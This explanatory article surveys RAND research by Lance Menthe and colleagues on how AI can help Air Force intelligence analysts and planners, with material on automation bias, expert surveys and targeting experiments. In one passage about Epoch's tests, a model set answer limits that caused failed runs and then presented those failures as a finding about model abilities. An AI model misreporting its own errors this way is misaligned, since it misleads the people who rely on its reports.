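# Lance Menthe on where machines can and cannot help military intelligence analysts

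## Menthe's work at RAND and the intelligence problem it addresses

Lance Menthe is a researcher at RAND, an American nonprofit policy research organization. Much of Menthe's work concerns how the U.S. Air Force gathers information and turns it into intelligence. RAND's *Lance Menthe* page lists 29 publications from 2008 to 2025. The largest group deals with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and use of information from aircraft, satellites and other sensors. A few cover unrelated subjects, such as where to base the F-35 fighter. Artificial intelligence (AI) first appears in the titles in 2020. Since then, the practical question has been which parts of intelligence and command work the Air Force can give to software and which parts people must keep doing.

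Much of this research comes from Project AIR FORCE, a division of RAND. RAND describes it as the Department of the Air Force's only federally funded research and development center devoted solely to studies and analyses. The government funds such centers, and outside organizations run them. RAND operates four, three for the Defense Department and one for Homeland Security.

Under this arrangement, requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine which topics RAND studies. Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues (2016) wrote *Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence*, on how the service should prepare its analysts, to answer two questions from Lt. Gen. Robert Otto, then the head of Air Force ISR, about what past operations taught and what new challenges lay ahead. Otto's office also helped to narrow the study, preferring that the team look at capability (what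 analysts are able to do) and leave out capacity (how many of them the Air Force needs), since covering both seemed too much for one project. That was a large omission, because a shortage of analysts was the best-known part of the problem.

The U.S. Air Force sponsors the research but does not dictate its conclusions. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), the Air Force justified the program by its freedom from "organizational bias," and RAND puts its reports through peer review. But these safeguards protect the conclusions more than the choice of subject. The teams take the Air Force's missions as given and ask how to staff and equip them.

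### The reports and who led them

Menthe's earliest ISR publications at RAND, from 2008, are about planning reconnaissance operations and assessing them afterward. Sherrill Lingel led the main methodology study, with Menthe last of six authors. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation*, published in 2012, is about how analysts could cope with the growing volume of video from drones. Menthe wrote it with Amado Cordova, Carl Rhodes and two others. He is ninth of the 15 authors on the 2016 report.

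AI became the main subject of Menthe's work in 2021. *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021) examined in two volumes what AI could do for intelligence analysts. According to RAND, the Air Force intelligence staff asked for the study at a time when analysts had to examine everything the sensors collected and had too little time left for harder problems. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) dealt with command and control (C2), which means planning military operations, assigning forces to them and directing them. In 2024, RAND published a series on the limits of AI for warfighters, in which Menthe led the summary volume and Joshua Steier led the volume on cybersecurity data.

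As of July 2026, the latest report on RAND's list was *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, March 31, 2025). It addresses sense-making, which means combining information from several sources into an account of what is happening, including finding and tracking targets.

Almost all of this work is joint, so it is hard to identify Menthe's own positions. A finding can't be credited to Menthe personally because Menthe is listed ninth of 15 authors, and even a paper that lists Menthe first, though better evidence, presents a team's views. The ideas most safely attributed to Menthe are those that recur in these papers under different lead authors. One of them goes back at least to a 2015 study that Menthe led. Alkire and colleagues quote its advice that the Air Force stop trying to copy with machines "what analysts already do well" and buy technology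 that lets analysts do more.

### From a sensor to a commander

The Air Force splits intelligence work into stages. Collection means flying the aircraft and pointing the sensor. According to the RAND team in 2012, processing then converts the raw information into a usable form, exploitation analyzes it to produce intelligence, and dissemination delivers the result to the people who need it. Most of the work after collection falls to the Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (AF DCGS), the network of sites where analysts examine what Air Force sensors collect. In 2012 it had about a dozen ground stations around the world, under a wing headquartered at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. The stations handed tasks to one another almost hourly because of weather, maintenance and time zones.

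The team imagined a day in a Baghdad neighborhood, based loosely on operations there in 2006. One episode shows the whole path from a radar detection to a commander's decision. At 1 p.m. the radar on a Global Hawk, a high-altitude drone, detects a vehicle moving near a river that coalition forces are watching for illegal crossings. An AF DCGS analyst must follow the radar information and make sure it reaches the rest of the crew. The ground commander decides to send a patrol to investigate.

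One Reaper drone is now circling a newly established patrol base, and a second is nearby with a spare camera, so the analysts' supervisor suggests that the first follow the patrol while the second watches the base. A Reaper's pilot and sensor operator may be in Nevada and do not belong to the AF DCGS, but the video travels over satellite and fiber links to an AF DCGS site. There, one imagery analyst keeps watching the screen and says aloud what appears on it. A colleague, the tactical communicator, relays this to the unit on the ground, normally by typing in a chat room, and passes the unit's requests back. The commander learns what is around the patrol while it is still moving.

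AF DCGS analysts are therefore involved twice in this episode, once with the radar hit and once with the video. They also write reports afterward, but the 2012 team regarded the live exchange as the main product and the written report as largely a record of it. Many of the analysts who spoke to Alkire and colleagues said that analysis can happen at any step of the process, not just at its official stage.

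### Why the data outgrew the analysts

The Air Force counted its drone coverage in combat air patrols, each able to watch an area around the clock with several aircraft taking turns. By the RAND team's figures, one Predator or Reaper patrol could require as many as 192 airmen, including 30 video analysts. The 30 covered every shift, along with leave and illness; at the larger sites, only three or four people were usually on duty for each video feed. The Pentagon wanted 65 patrols, which would require 1,950 video analysts with one narrow-view camera per patrol, a heavy but conceivable demand.

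New wide-area sensors could sharply increase the number of analysts needed. Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force began to deploy on Reapers in 2011, could supply ten or more video views at once, and its planned successor, ARGUS, could supply 65. The team treated each view as equivalent to one Predator camera, and by that count the number of views would rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, 3,900 views would require 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force.

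The team called this a fictitious "scare number." Using the crews that sites actually employed instead of the official standard would cut it roughly in half, and nobody had established that a wide-area view needs the same attention as a camera following troops. Later citations left out these qualifications. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, Lt. Gen. Larry James, then the Air Force's ISR chief, cited RAND's figure of more than 100,000 analysts needed by 2016 and concluded, "We have to let the machine do all that." Alkire and colleagues later wrote that the Air Force would need 100,000 at the end of the decade if it kept examining video by hand. The calculation is good evidence that the old staffing rule could not last, but poor evidence of how many analysts the Air Force would have needed in any particular year.

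Still, the worry behind it was widely shared. Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) included charts from the study beside a 2010 warning by Lt. Gen. David Deptula, James's predecessor, that the service would find itself "swimming in sensors and drowning in data."

The RAND team advised the Air Force to assign a separate analyst to each feed that needs live monitoring, rather than save staff by giving each analyst more screens. The team had looked at how security guards watch several screens and found British experiments from the early 1970s, in which volunteers watched staged prison footage and pressed a button whenever they saw something suspicious. They caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 percent with four or nine, and 64 percent or less with 16. Performance also dropped in the second hour of watching. Missed incidents matter more in combat than in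 a shop, because soldiers under fire may not survive them.

The team's remedy was mostly organizational and came from reality television, which also monitors many cameras day and night. After visiting a working control room, the team recommended a similar layout for the AF DCGS, with a shared display of all the feeds, a searchable video archive, and a standard vocabulary for chat. The largest proposed change was to assign crews to an area instead of an aircraft. In the Baghdad scenario, the crew grows from five people at midnight to ten at noon as missions begin, drawing on a pool of colleagues who otherwise do less urgent work. A supervisor decides which video needs watching now and which can wait. Software that recognizes targets might one day take over some of the watching, but in 2012 the team judged it not ready.

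By 2016 the diagnosis had become more complicated. Alkire and colleagues expected too much data in some places and too little in others. A well-armed opponent can keep reconnaissance aircraft away from the things a commander most wants to see, and faster sorting cannot recover data that no sensor collected. The right information also had to reach the right people in time. These findings rest largely on expert judgment, since they draw on interviews, a literature review, future war scenarios and a survey that 54 of 250 invited people answered.

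The team divided software tools into those that help a person do a task faster, those that do the task alone, and those, such as shared databases, that support both. For work on a single type of sensor data, the team favored investing in the first kind. Fully automatic tools tended to suit one narrow task each, and people distrusted them, forgiving a machine's errors less readily than a colleague's. The team also wanted analysts to stop examining everything as it arrived. Software would label and store incoming data, and analysts would retrieve what they needed to answer a question. They would then spend less time on routine viewing and more on combining sources and judging what an opponent intends.

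In the 2016 report, Alkire and colleagues followed Menthe's 2015 study in thinking that software could already detect vehicles in video under good conditions, but would probably not classify them in a crowded scene until after 2025. They did not expect software to predict an event such as a terrorist attack fully automatically until 2030 or later, if ever. These forecasts predate large language models, so they are a poor guide to what is possible now.

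AI reached the AF DCGS well before those dates. In March 2021 Breaking Defense (2021) reported an official's claim that AI had raised analysts' "data production" tenfold, and that one cell of analysts had produced more in three months than the rest of the Air Force in a year. Even if these figures are right, volume was only part of the problem, and they don't show how accurate the output was or whether commanders could use it.

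### Machine learning, expert systems and human–machine teaming

The later reports depend on a distinction between two kinds of AI. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in example data instead of following rules written by people. A developer might give it thousands of aerial images in which analysts have marked the trucks, and the software then looks for trucks in unmarked images. Its accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new images resemble the marked ones.

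An expert system is an older kind of AI that applies rules and facts written down by specialists. Suppose an air-defense specialist records that a certain radar normally operates close to missile launchers. When a sensor picks up that radar, the system can alert an analyst to search nearby for launchers, and the analyst can read the rule behind the alert. The system needs no example images, but it can use only what the specialist thought to write down. Warren and colleagues still saw a use for such systems in 2025.

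Either kind can be part of human–machine teaming, in which people and software each do part of a task and check or build on each other's output. The RAND team had described a simple form in 2012, in which software would monitor the drone video continuously and alert an analyst to inspect the segments that seemed important. The analyst would then decide what the images showed and what to tell the unit on the ground.

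AI and machine learning help with the Air Force's intelligence problem when the Air Force implements them well and pairs them with analysts who have the right skills and training. Menthe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these tools do not solve the problem by themselves, and the reports before and after theirs support that view.

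## Dividing intelligence work between analysts and machines

The 2021 study by Menthe and colleagues found that analysts were short of time. Routine tasks crowded out the larger strategic analyses that future threats would require. The team based its view of those threats on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which shifted the Pentagon's attention from terrorism toward China and Russia. Analysts also lost time because their software and databases did not make information easy to find.

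The argument implies a rough division of labor. Software would do part of the routine work of examining incoming data and help analysts find information the Air Force already has. People would keep the strategic work and check the software's output.

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) divides the work in more detail. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, wrote it with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Washington and Canberra. It focuses on analysts who combine every kind of source and on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Software would translate foreign languages, maintain databases and draw charts. It would also speed up searches and checks on how secret a document should be. People would question the software's predictions, add context and common sense, and handle sensitive or unusual cases.

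The 2021 argument ends with the condition that the software helps only if analysts have the right skills and training. An analyst who has spent years describing drone video for troops does not become an expert on Chinese air defenses because a machine has freed up some time. Analysts also need to keep the time they save, which managers can easily fill with more images.

### An invented example

Suppose a reconnaissance flight brings back 10,000 images, and 20 of them show a missile launcher. A detector catches 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other images. It flags 19 images with launchers and about 200 without. Analysts check about 219 images instead of 10,000, which cuts their viewing by almost 98 percent.

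Only about one in 12 of the detector's flags marks a real launcher, although the detector is fairly accurate. Launchers are so rare that a small error rate on everything else produces far more false alarms than hits. An analyst who passed the flags on unchecked would report 200 launchers that do not exist. This is over-reliance, or accepting a machine's output without as much checking as its actual error rate warrants.

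Analysts can easily find false alarms because they open every flagged image. The twentieth launcher, which the machine missed, is among the 9,781 unflagged images that nobody will look at, so examining the flagged images more carefully will not reveal it. A spot check of 500 unflagged images would have about a 5 percent chance of including it.

The detector can still be worth using if it misses one launcher, because a tired analyst working through all 10,000 images might miss several. The miss becomes dangerous when people assume the unflagged images are empty and, for example, tell a commander that a valley holds no launchers because the detector flagged nothing there.

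The time saved in this example can easily be used up by examining more images. With the detector, analysts who could once examine 10,000 images can cover about 456,000 with the same effort. Managers decide how to use the time that software saves, and if they use it all to cover 46 times as many images, the Air Force gets much wider coverage but no additional strategic analysis.

### The 2025 advice

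Warren and colleagues turned from whether AI can help to how the Air Force should introduce it. Their advice can be arranged in roughly the order a unit would need it.

1. **Choose tools that fit existing work.** Analysts tire of new tools, so intelligence wings and Air Operations Centers, which plan and direct air operations, should adopt few of them. They should favor tools that fit into current workflows and need less training support. A launcher detector that puts its flags in the image viewer analysts already use would suit this advice better than one with its own screen and a week-long course.

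2. **Begin with AI that changes little.** Warren and colleagues expect the Air Force to need disruptive AI later, and they see early, nondisruptive tools as preparation for it. The detector mostly changes which images an analyst opens. A system that combined images, radar and intercepted signals and then proposed a launcher's location would change who makes the judgment.

3. **Keep expert systems in view.** There may be too few images of a rare launcher to train a detector well, but a specialist can still write a rule about where such launchers usually park.

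4. **Assess the risks before adoption.** Any organization that proposes a tool should examine its social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. The team carried out such an assessment on a notional AI system.

5. **Teach analysts how the training data predict errors.** Suppose developers trained the launcher detector almost entirely on desert images, and 400 of the 10,000 new images show snow. An analyst who knows this can open those 400 by hand. The total rises to at most about 619 images, still a saving of about 94 percent, and the analyst is now looking where the detector is most likely to have missed something.

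6. **Plan against skill atrophy.** This is the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. The team wants the department's Chief Data and AI Officer to draw up a plan, which could include datasets for training analysts and helping them recognize useful data in real operations.

The fifth step depends on good records. Warren and colleagues want people to build datasets carefully and attach the right metadata, such as when, where and with which sensor the Air Force collected each item. Without it, an analyst may have no way of knowing that the detector's training data included few examples of snow.

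The first and fifth steps conflict somewhat, because a tool that needs little training is easier to adopt, but learning to predict its errors takes training. The Air Force could make the controls simple and spend the instruction time on the tool's weaknesses. Cutting that instruction because the tool is easy to operate would be a mistake.

### How people treat a machine's answers

The advice assumes that analysts who know a system can err will check it, but recent experiments give reason to doubt that people do this reliably. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in all.

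Each participant answered seven questions designed to prompt a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a confident explanation.

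In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory. Those with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. The effect on their scores was large:

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

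Participants with the chatbot were also more confident (77 out of 100, against 65 for those without it), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Within that limit, people without the chatbot answered 33 percent of questions correctly, while those who used it on at least two questions scored 71 percent when it was right and 12 percent when it was wrong. This matters for analysts who support troops in real time, because they benefit most from fast answers but have the least time to check them.

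In the third experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each correct answer and told them at once whether they were right. This group rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20 percent in the group without payment or feedback, but still followed more than half. Because the experiment combined payment and feedback, it can't show how much each contributed.

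These rates do not carry over directly to the launcher detector, because the participants were not intelligence analysts and the experimenters made the chatbot wrong far more often than a useful tool should be. If analysts accepted false flags as often as the first group accepted wrong answers, about 160 of the 200 would get through. Trained analysts would probably do much better, because they can look at the image and see that there is no launcher. A long run of false alarms could instead lead them to dismiss a real launcher. Shaw and Nave also acknowledge that deferring to a machine can be sensible when the machine is usually better.

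The third experiment may be the most useful for the Air Force, because it shows what makes people check. But analysts often lack the immediate feedback that helped the participants. Nobody tells them that an image they didn't open showed a launcher, and they may wait months to learn whether they judged an opponent's intentions correctly.

A written assessment is also harder to check than a flag on an image. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its area. An overworked analyst could accept a clear, well-organized paragraph without noticing that the model had selected which evidence to emphasize.

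Recruiting analysts who reason well may not stop them from following wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers. In the second, trust in AI predicted who followed the chatbot, but scores on that test did not. This supports Warren and colleagues' advice to teach analysts where a particular system fails, so that their trust matches its record.

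### When models attempt the higher analysis

In the 2021 study's division of labor, machines do routine tasks and people do the harder thinking. General-purpose models now attempt much of that thinking too, so an Air Force plan built around routine tasks may already be going out of date.

SCSP made a version of this case in 2024. It forecast that within three years language models would probably solve complex problems, collect and sort data, and quickly deliver large numbers of well-reasoned assessments. Many intelligence managers had banned language models or limited them to narrow uses like summarizing documents. SCSP thought their caution about the technical limits was justified at the time, but it rejected the view that AI was "just another software tool." It urged managers to make reasoned bets on what models would do in three to five years instead of planning around what they could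 do that year.

In practice, this meant breaking the analytic process into parts, automating some of them, and setting up teams of people and machines with explicit rules about what the people are responsible for. SCSP argues that a model can process far more material than an analyst can. A typical assessment rests on a few strong pieces of evidence that an analyst has gathered and weighed by hand, so the analyst can easily miss a piece that contradicts the main argument.

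SCSP and Warren and colleagues both expect large changes and differ mainly on how to approach them. Tools that fit the current workflow are easier to adopt. But the Air Force built that workflow around what people and older software could do, so a tool chosen to fit it may preserve steps that are no longer needed.

SCSP's forecast has held up well. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Those gaps had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts.

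The advice to predict errors from training data is harder to apply to models trained on a vast range of text. An analyst can learn that a launcher detector was trained on few images with snow, but it is much harder to say what is rare in a text model's training data, or how a gap there would affect its judgment of an opponent's plans. For such models, analysts will probably learn more from a record of past failures on similar work.

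Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has started keeping such a record for its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

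The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An intelligence analyst would make the same kind of mistake by concluding that an enemy radar had gone silent when the Air Force's own receiver had failed.

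In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a test of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability.

Epoch's work differs from military intelligence, where sources are secret and opponents try to deceive. Epoch's results still support keeping people responsible for the final judgment, at least for now, but they give less support to reserving a fixed list of tasks for people. Fable 5.1 was already good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in daily work. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models meet the standard for them.

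SCSP suggested that reviewing finished analysis could take less time, because several reviewers do overlapping work. This looks riskier in light of the Wharton results. A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the model's answer is well placed to catch a persuasive mistake, so removing that reviewer to save time also removes a check.

### Keeping analysts in practice

Many analysts learn by doing tedious, routine work. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can get worse at diagnosis without it. Nobody has shown that the same happens to Air Force analysts, but the risk is plausible enough to plan for.

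The launcher example suggests that analysts would first lose their ability to search a scene without help and their sense of what ordinary roads and villages look like. Before they had the detector, they saw 20 launchers and 9,980 other images. Now they see 19 launchers and about 200 other images that look enough like launchers for the software to flag them by mistake. They still get almost as much practice at recognizing launchers, but far less at the other two skills, which they would need if the detector failed or an opponent learned to hide from it.

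One remedy is for analysts to keep some of the routine work. If they examined one batch in ten entirely by hand, they would view an average of about 1,200 images per batch, which still saves 88 percent of the original work. They could compare their findings with the detector's and see some of the launchers it had missed. This would give them practice, feedback and a running estimate of the detector's error rate.

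Exercises could cover situations that analysts rarely meet. In 2016, Alkire and colleagues recommended new or broader exercises to prepare analysts for operations other than irregular warfare (fighting insurgents and similar groups). They wanted analysts to be ready for a different kind of war, but the same method would also suit practicing skills that automation leaves unused. The training datasets that Warren and colleagues proposed could supply the material.

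Strategic analysis is harder to protect in this way because its questions seldom have a known correct answer. Junior analysts learn it partly by drafting an argument and having a senior colleague critique it. If a model writes the first draft, they get less practice forming hypotheses and may get fewer of those critiques. Supervisors could ask them to write down their own judgment and main evidence before they open the model's draft. This would slow the work somewhat and need testing with real analysts, but it would let supervisors see whether the analysts could have done the work alone.

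## Matching an AI system to a targeting or planning decision

An analyst who searches images for missile launchers wants to know what is there, while planners in an Air Operations Center decide which targets to attack, when, and with which aircraft and weapons. In 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked RAND how AI could help with decisions like these. Walsh and colleagues responded with a method for judging whether an AI system suits a particular problem.

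The method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem by rating it on ten characteristics, such as how fast people must decide and how much is at stake.
2. Describe the AI system by rating it on eight capabilities, such as its speed and how well people can understand its answers.
3. Compare the two. The system may not apply, may apply if developers fix a named gap, or may apply as it stands.
4. Choose the measures of success before testing starts.
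5. Build the most promising systems and test them.

### Why winning at games was weak evidence

When the team began, AI's best-known successes were in games such as chess, Go and StarCraft II, a video game of resource-gathering and combat. The team therefore rated ten games and test environments alongside ten military processes. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and higher numbers mean harder problems. The table compares chess with the master air attack plan, the daily schedule that assigns aircraft to missions.

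| Characteristic | What a high rating means | Chess | Air attack plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | People must plan and replan quickly | 3 | 2 |
| Rate of environment change | Past experience soon goes out of date | 0 | 2 |
| Problem complexity | There are very many possible situations and actions | 2 | 2 |
| Reducibility | The problem does not split into independent parts | 3 | 2 |
| Data availability | Few good examples exist for training and testing | 0 | 3 |
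| Environmental clutter | Irrelevant or false signals hide the real ones | 0 | 1 |
| Randomness of outcomes | The same action can have different results | 0 | 0 |
| Clarity of goals | It is hard to say how good a result is | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete information | Much about the situation or the enemy is unknown | 0 | 2 |
| Operational risks and benefits | Lives or equipment are at stake | 0 | 3 |

The median game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics to some degree, and the median military process had nine. One difference is how much data an AI system can learn from. A chess program can play unlimited practice games against itself, and AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go, learned from the equivalent of hundreds of centuries of play. For personnel recovery (finding and rescuing people such as a missing aircrew), the Air Force has only dozens of past cases and no simulator. Another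 difference is clutter, since a radar crew must pick out aircraft while an opponent jams the signal, whereas chess players can see every piece.

StarCraft II is closer to war because players can't see everything and must handle several connected tasks at once. But its rules never change and losing has no real consequences, so an AI system that won showed skill under conditions that military planners rarely have.

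Only one officer rated each military process, so any single rating could be inaccurate. The overall gap is more reliable, because even if every military rating were one point too high, the median process would still have 7.5 of the characteristics.

### What the expert panel asked for

The team then asked a panel of AI researchers from government laboratories, research centers, industry, universities and the armed forces which capabilities each characteristic calls for. The panelists rated all 80 pairings of a characteristic with a capability on a nine-point scale, discussed one another's answers online, and rated the pairings again. Walsh and colleagues report that 49 people took part, but only 25 completed the last round. Most worked in military settings.

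The panel judged 36 pairings extremely important. Robustness, the ability to give reasonable output in unexpected conditions, was essential for nine of the ten characteristics. Assuredness, meaning an expert can confirm the system works as intended, was essential for seven. Optimality, or finding the best possible answer, was essential only when the stakes were high. Panelists pointed out that "optimal" means little when goals are unclear or much is unknown, and that a fast-moving operation may leave no time to find the best answer.

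### Scoring two ways to plan an air attack

The team applied these judgments to two ways of producing the air attack plan. A mixed-integer program describes the whole schedule mathematically, restricting some quantities, such as the number of aircraft, to whole numbers. Software then searches for the schedule with the highest total value. A greedy heuristic assigns aircraft to the most important mission first, then moves down the list until the aircraft run out.

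Suppose four aircraft are available. One mission needs all four and is worth 10 points, and two others need two aircraft each and are worth 8 points apiece. The heuristic selects the 10-point mission, while the exact program selects the other two for a total of 16 points.

To score each method, the team multiplied its rating on each capability by the ratings of the characteristics that call for that capability, then added the results. In the table, the first number in each cell is the method's rating and the second is the combined weight of those characteristics.

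| Capability | Meaning | Mixed-integer program | Greedy heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | Copes with larger problems without much more time or memory | 0 × 6 = 0 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Data efficiency | Needs little training data | 4 × 9 = 36 | 4 × 9 = 36 |
| Soundness | Gives only valid answers | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Optimality | Finds the best answer | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
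| Robustness | Copes with the unexpected | 2 × 16 = 32 | 2 × 16 = 32 |
| Learning | Improves with experience | 0 × 11 = 0 | 0 × 11 = 0 |
| Explainability | Experts can understand its answers | 3 × 8 = 24 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| Assuredness | Experts can confirm that it works as intended | 4 × 13 = 52 | 4 × 13 = 52 |
| **Total** | | **176** | **199** |

The two methods tie on five of the eight capabilities. The heuristic gains 24 points for speed and 8 for being easier to explain, and loses 9 because its plans are worse. By this scoring, the simpler heuristic suits the job better.

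The speed ratings are questionable, however. On the team's scale, a method earns a 4 only if its running time stays constant as the problem grows, and a 2 if the time grows in proportion. The team gave the heuristic a 4 but described its running time as growing linearly or more slowly. By the team's description, the exact program should get a 1 instead of a 0. If the heuristic got a 2 and the exact program a 1, their totals would be 187 and 182, nearly a tie.

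Walsh and colleagues also ran both methods on a test problem with 20 aircraft, four tankers and 50 possible missions. The heuristic produced a plan within 17 percent of the best possible value in two seconds. The exact program overtook it after ten minutes and came within 2 percent after ten hours. Both plans included about the same number of missions (31 and 32), but the exact program's set was more valuable and made better use of the tankers, with each tanker flight serving an average of 7.5 missions, compared with 2.6 in the heuristic's plan.

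These results are more useful to a planner than the totals because they show that the choice depends on the time available. Air Force doctrine allows 24 hours to prepare the plan, which is enough for the exact program. But in the 1991 Gulf War, 20 to 40 percent of flights changed between planning and execution, and a planner who must rework the schedule in five minutes would do better with the heuristic. The exact program would also take longer on larger problems.

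The team combined the heuristic with the exact program. The heuristic supplies a usable plan at once, and the exact program improves that plan for as long as time allows. This hybrid scored 200, only one point more than the heuristic alone, but the timing results are a stronger reason to use it.

A high score also doesn't mean that a system performs best. The same method gave AlphaZero 33 points for chess and gave alpha-beta pruning, an older search technique, 85, even though AlphaZero plays better. The older technique scored higher because experts can check it and explain its moves. That preference is sensible when lives are at stake, but a commander should know that it is built into the score.

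### Robustness and hybrid systems

None of the ten AI systems the team rated had every capability. The four that learn from experience averaged 0.8 out of 4 for robustness and zero for assuredness, while the six that don't averaged 2 and 3.3. The team therefore recommended investing in robustness and assuredness, and combining methods with different strengths.

One experiment tested such a combination in a modified version of StarCraft II. A learning program steered an aircraft and tried to label two ground units as friend or foe. With a perfect sensor, it came close to the maximum score of 20 after about 50 hours of training. When the team made the sensor unreliable at a distance, the program failed to keep track of both units and scored below 10 even after 200 hours. Its score passed 10 when the team added an expert component that was programmed with how the sensor's accuracy varied with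 range and recommended where to fly. This is good evidence that built-in knowledge can help a learning system handle sensor noise, though only in a simple game with two targets on fixed patrols.

Another case study combined software with human knowledge to plan the rescue of a missing aircrew. There were too few past rescues to train a model, and people could not work through all the possible sequences of events by hand. A specialist therefore estimated how strongly one event affects another, such as how effectively control of the air would keep enemy fighters away from the crash site. The software combined these estimates to compare courses of action, so its advice could be only as good as the estimates.

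The list of ten systems includes no large language models, so the ratings are a poor guide to the tools the Air Force might buy now. Planners can still use the method by rating a newer system on the same eight capabilities.

### Three kinds of measures

A tool can pass its technical tests and still be useless in an operations center, so Walsh and colleagues separate three kinds of measures. Measures of performance describe the tool itself, such as how long it takes to produce an attack plan and how many of its assignments are invalid. Measures of effectiveness describe the military result, such as the share of targets destroyed or how many aircraft remain free for urgent tasks. Measures of suitability cover whether people can use and maintain the tool in its real setting, such as whether it works with the center's existing software and whether trained staff can fix its errors.

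Suitability also depends on whether users trust the system. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot in an earlier test who was convinced that an AI assistant was dangerous and switched it off before it could help, so its accuracy made no difference.

Effectiveness is the hardest to measure, because a good decision can fail when the weather changes or the enemy does something unexpected. The team advised against judging decisions by mission outcomes alone and suggested also simulating how they would have turned out in other conditions.

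The team collected 241 measures from 30 programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and most of them assessed performance. Of the performance measures, 62 percent concerned soundness or optimality and only 10 percent concerned robustness, which the expert panel had ranked first.

### What the study leaves to people

Walsh and colleagues leave it to "responsible officials" to decide how to weigh operational risks against benefits. These officials may have to compare things with no common unit, such as lives and money, and exclude some options for reasons of law, custom, ethics or decency. They make these judgments before the technical comparison because the team can't decide whether a system is worth considering without them.

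People also supply the ratings. The team wrote that analysts and decision-makers cannot avoid value judgments under uncertainty, and that its method is meant to make those judgments explicit early. A reader who disagrees with the air attack plan's score can find the rating behind it and change it, as with the speed ratings above.

The study lists full autonomy, human supervision and human approval as possible arrangements, but it does not specify who must approve a strike. It also sets aside wider questions of doctrine and organization.

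### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force began comparing crews with and without AI in two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second, held in Las Vegas that summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work unaided, built software to help them, and then compared crews with and without it.

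Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the group running the experiments, told The War Zone that the software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software generated 30 times as many options as the human teams and was about as accurate.

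Some of the options were faulty. Claude said, for example, that the software might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds that would interfere with it. He blamed the short development time and expected later versions to account for such conditions. The Department of War likewise reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

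A tool that produces many solutions creates a checking problem even if 90 percent of them are valid. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 90 percent validity, a crew would have to find more than 600 invalid solutions, and at 70 percent, more than 1,800. A commander needs only a few good options for each target, so most of the solutions would add to the crew's checking and be of little use.

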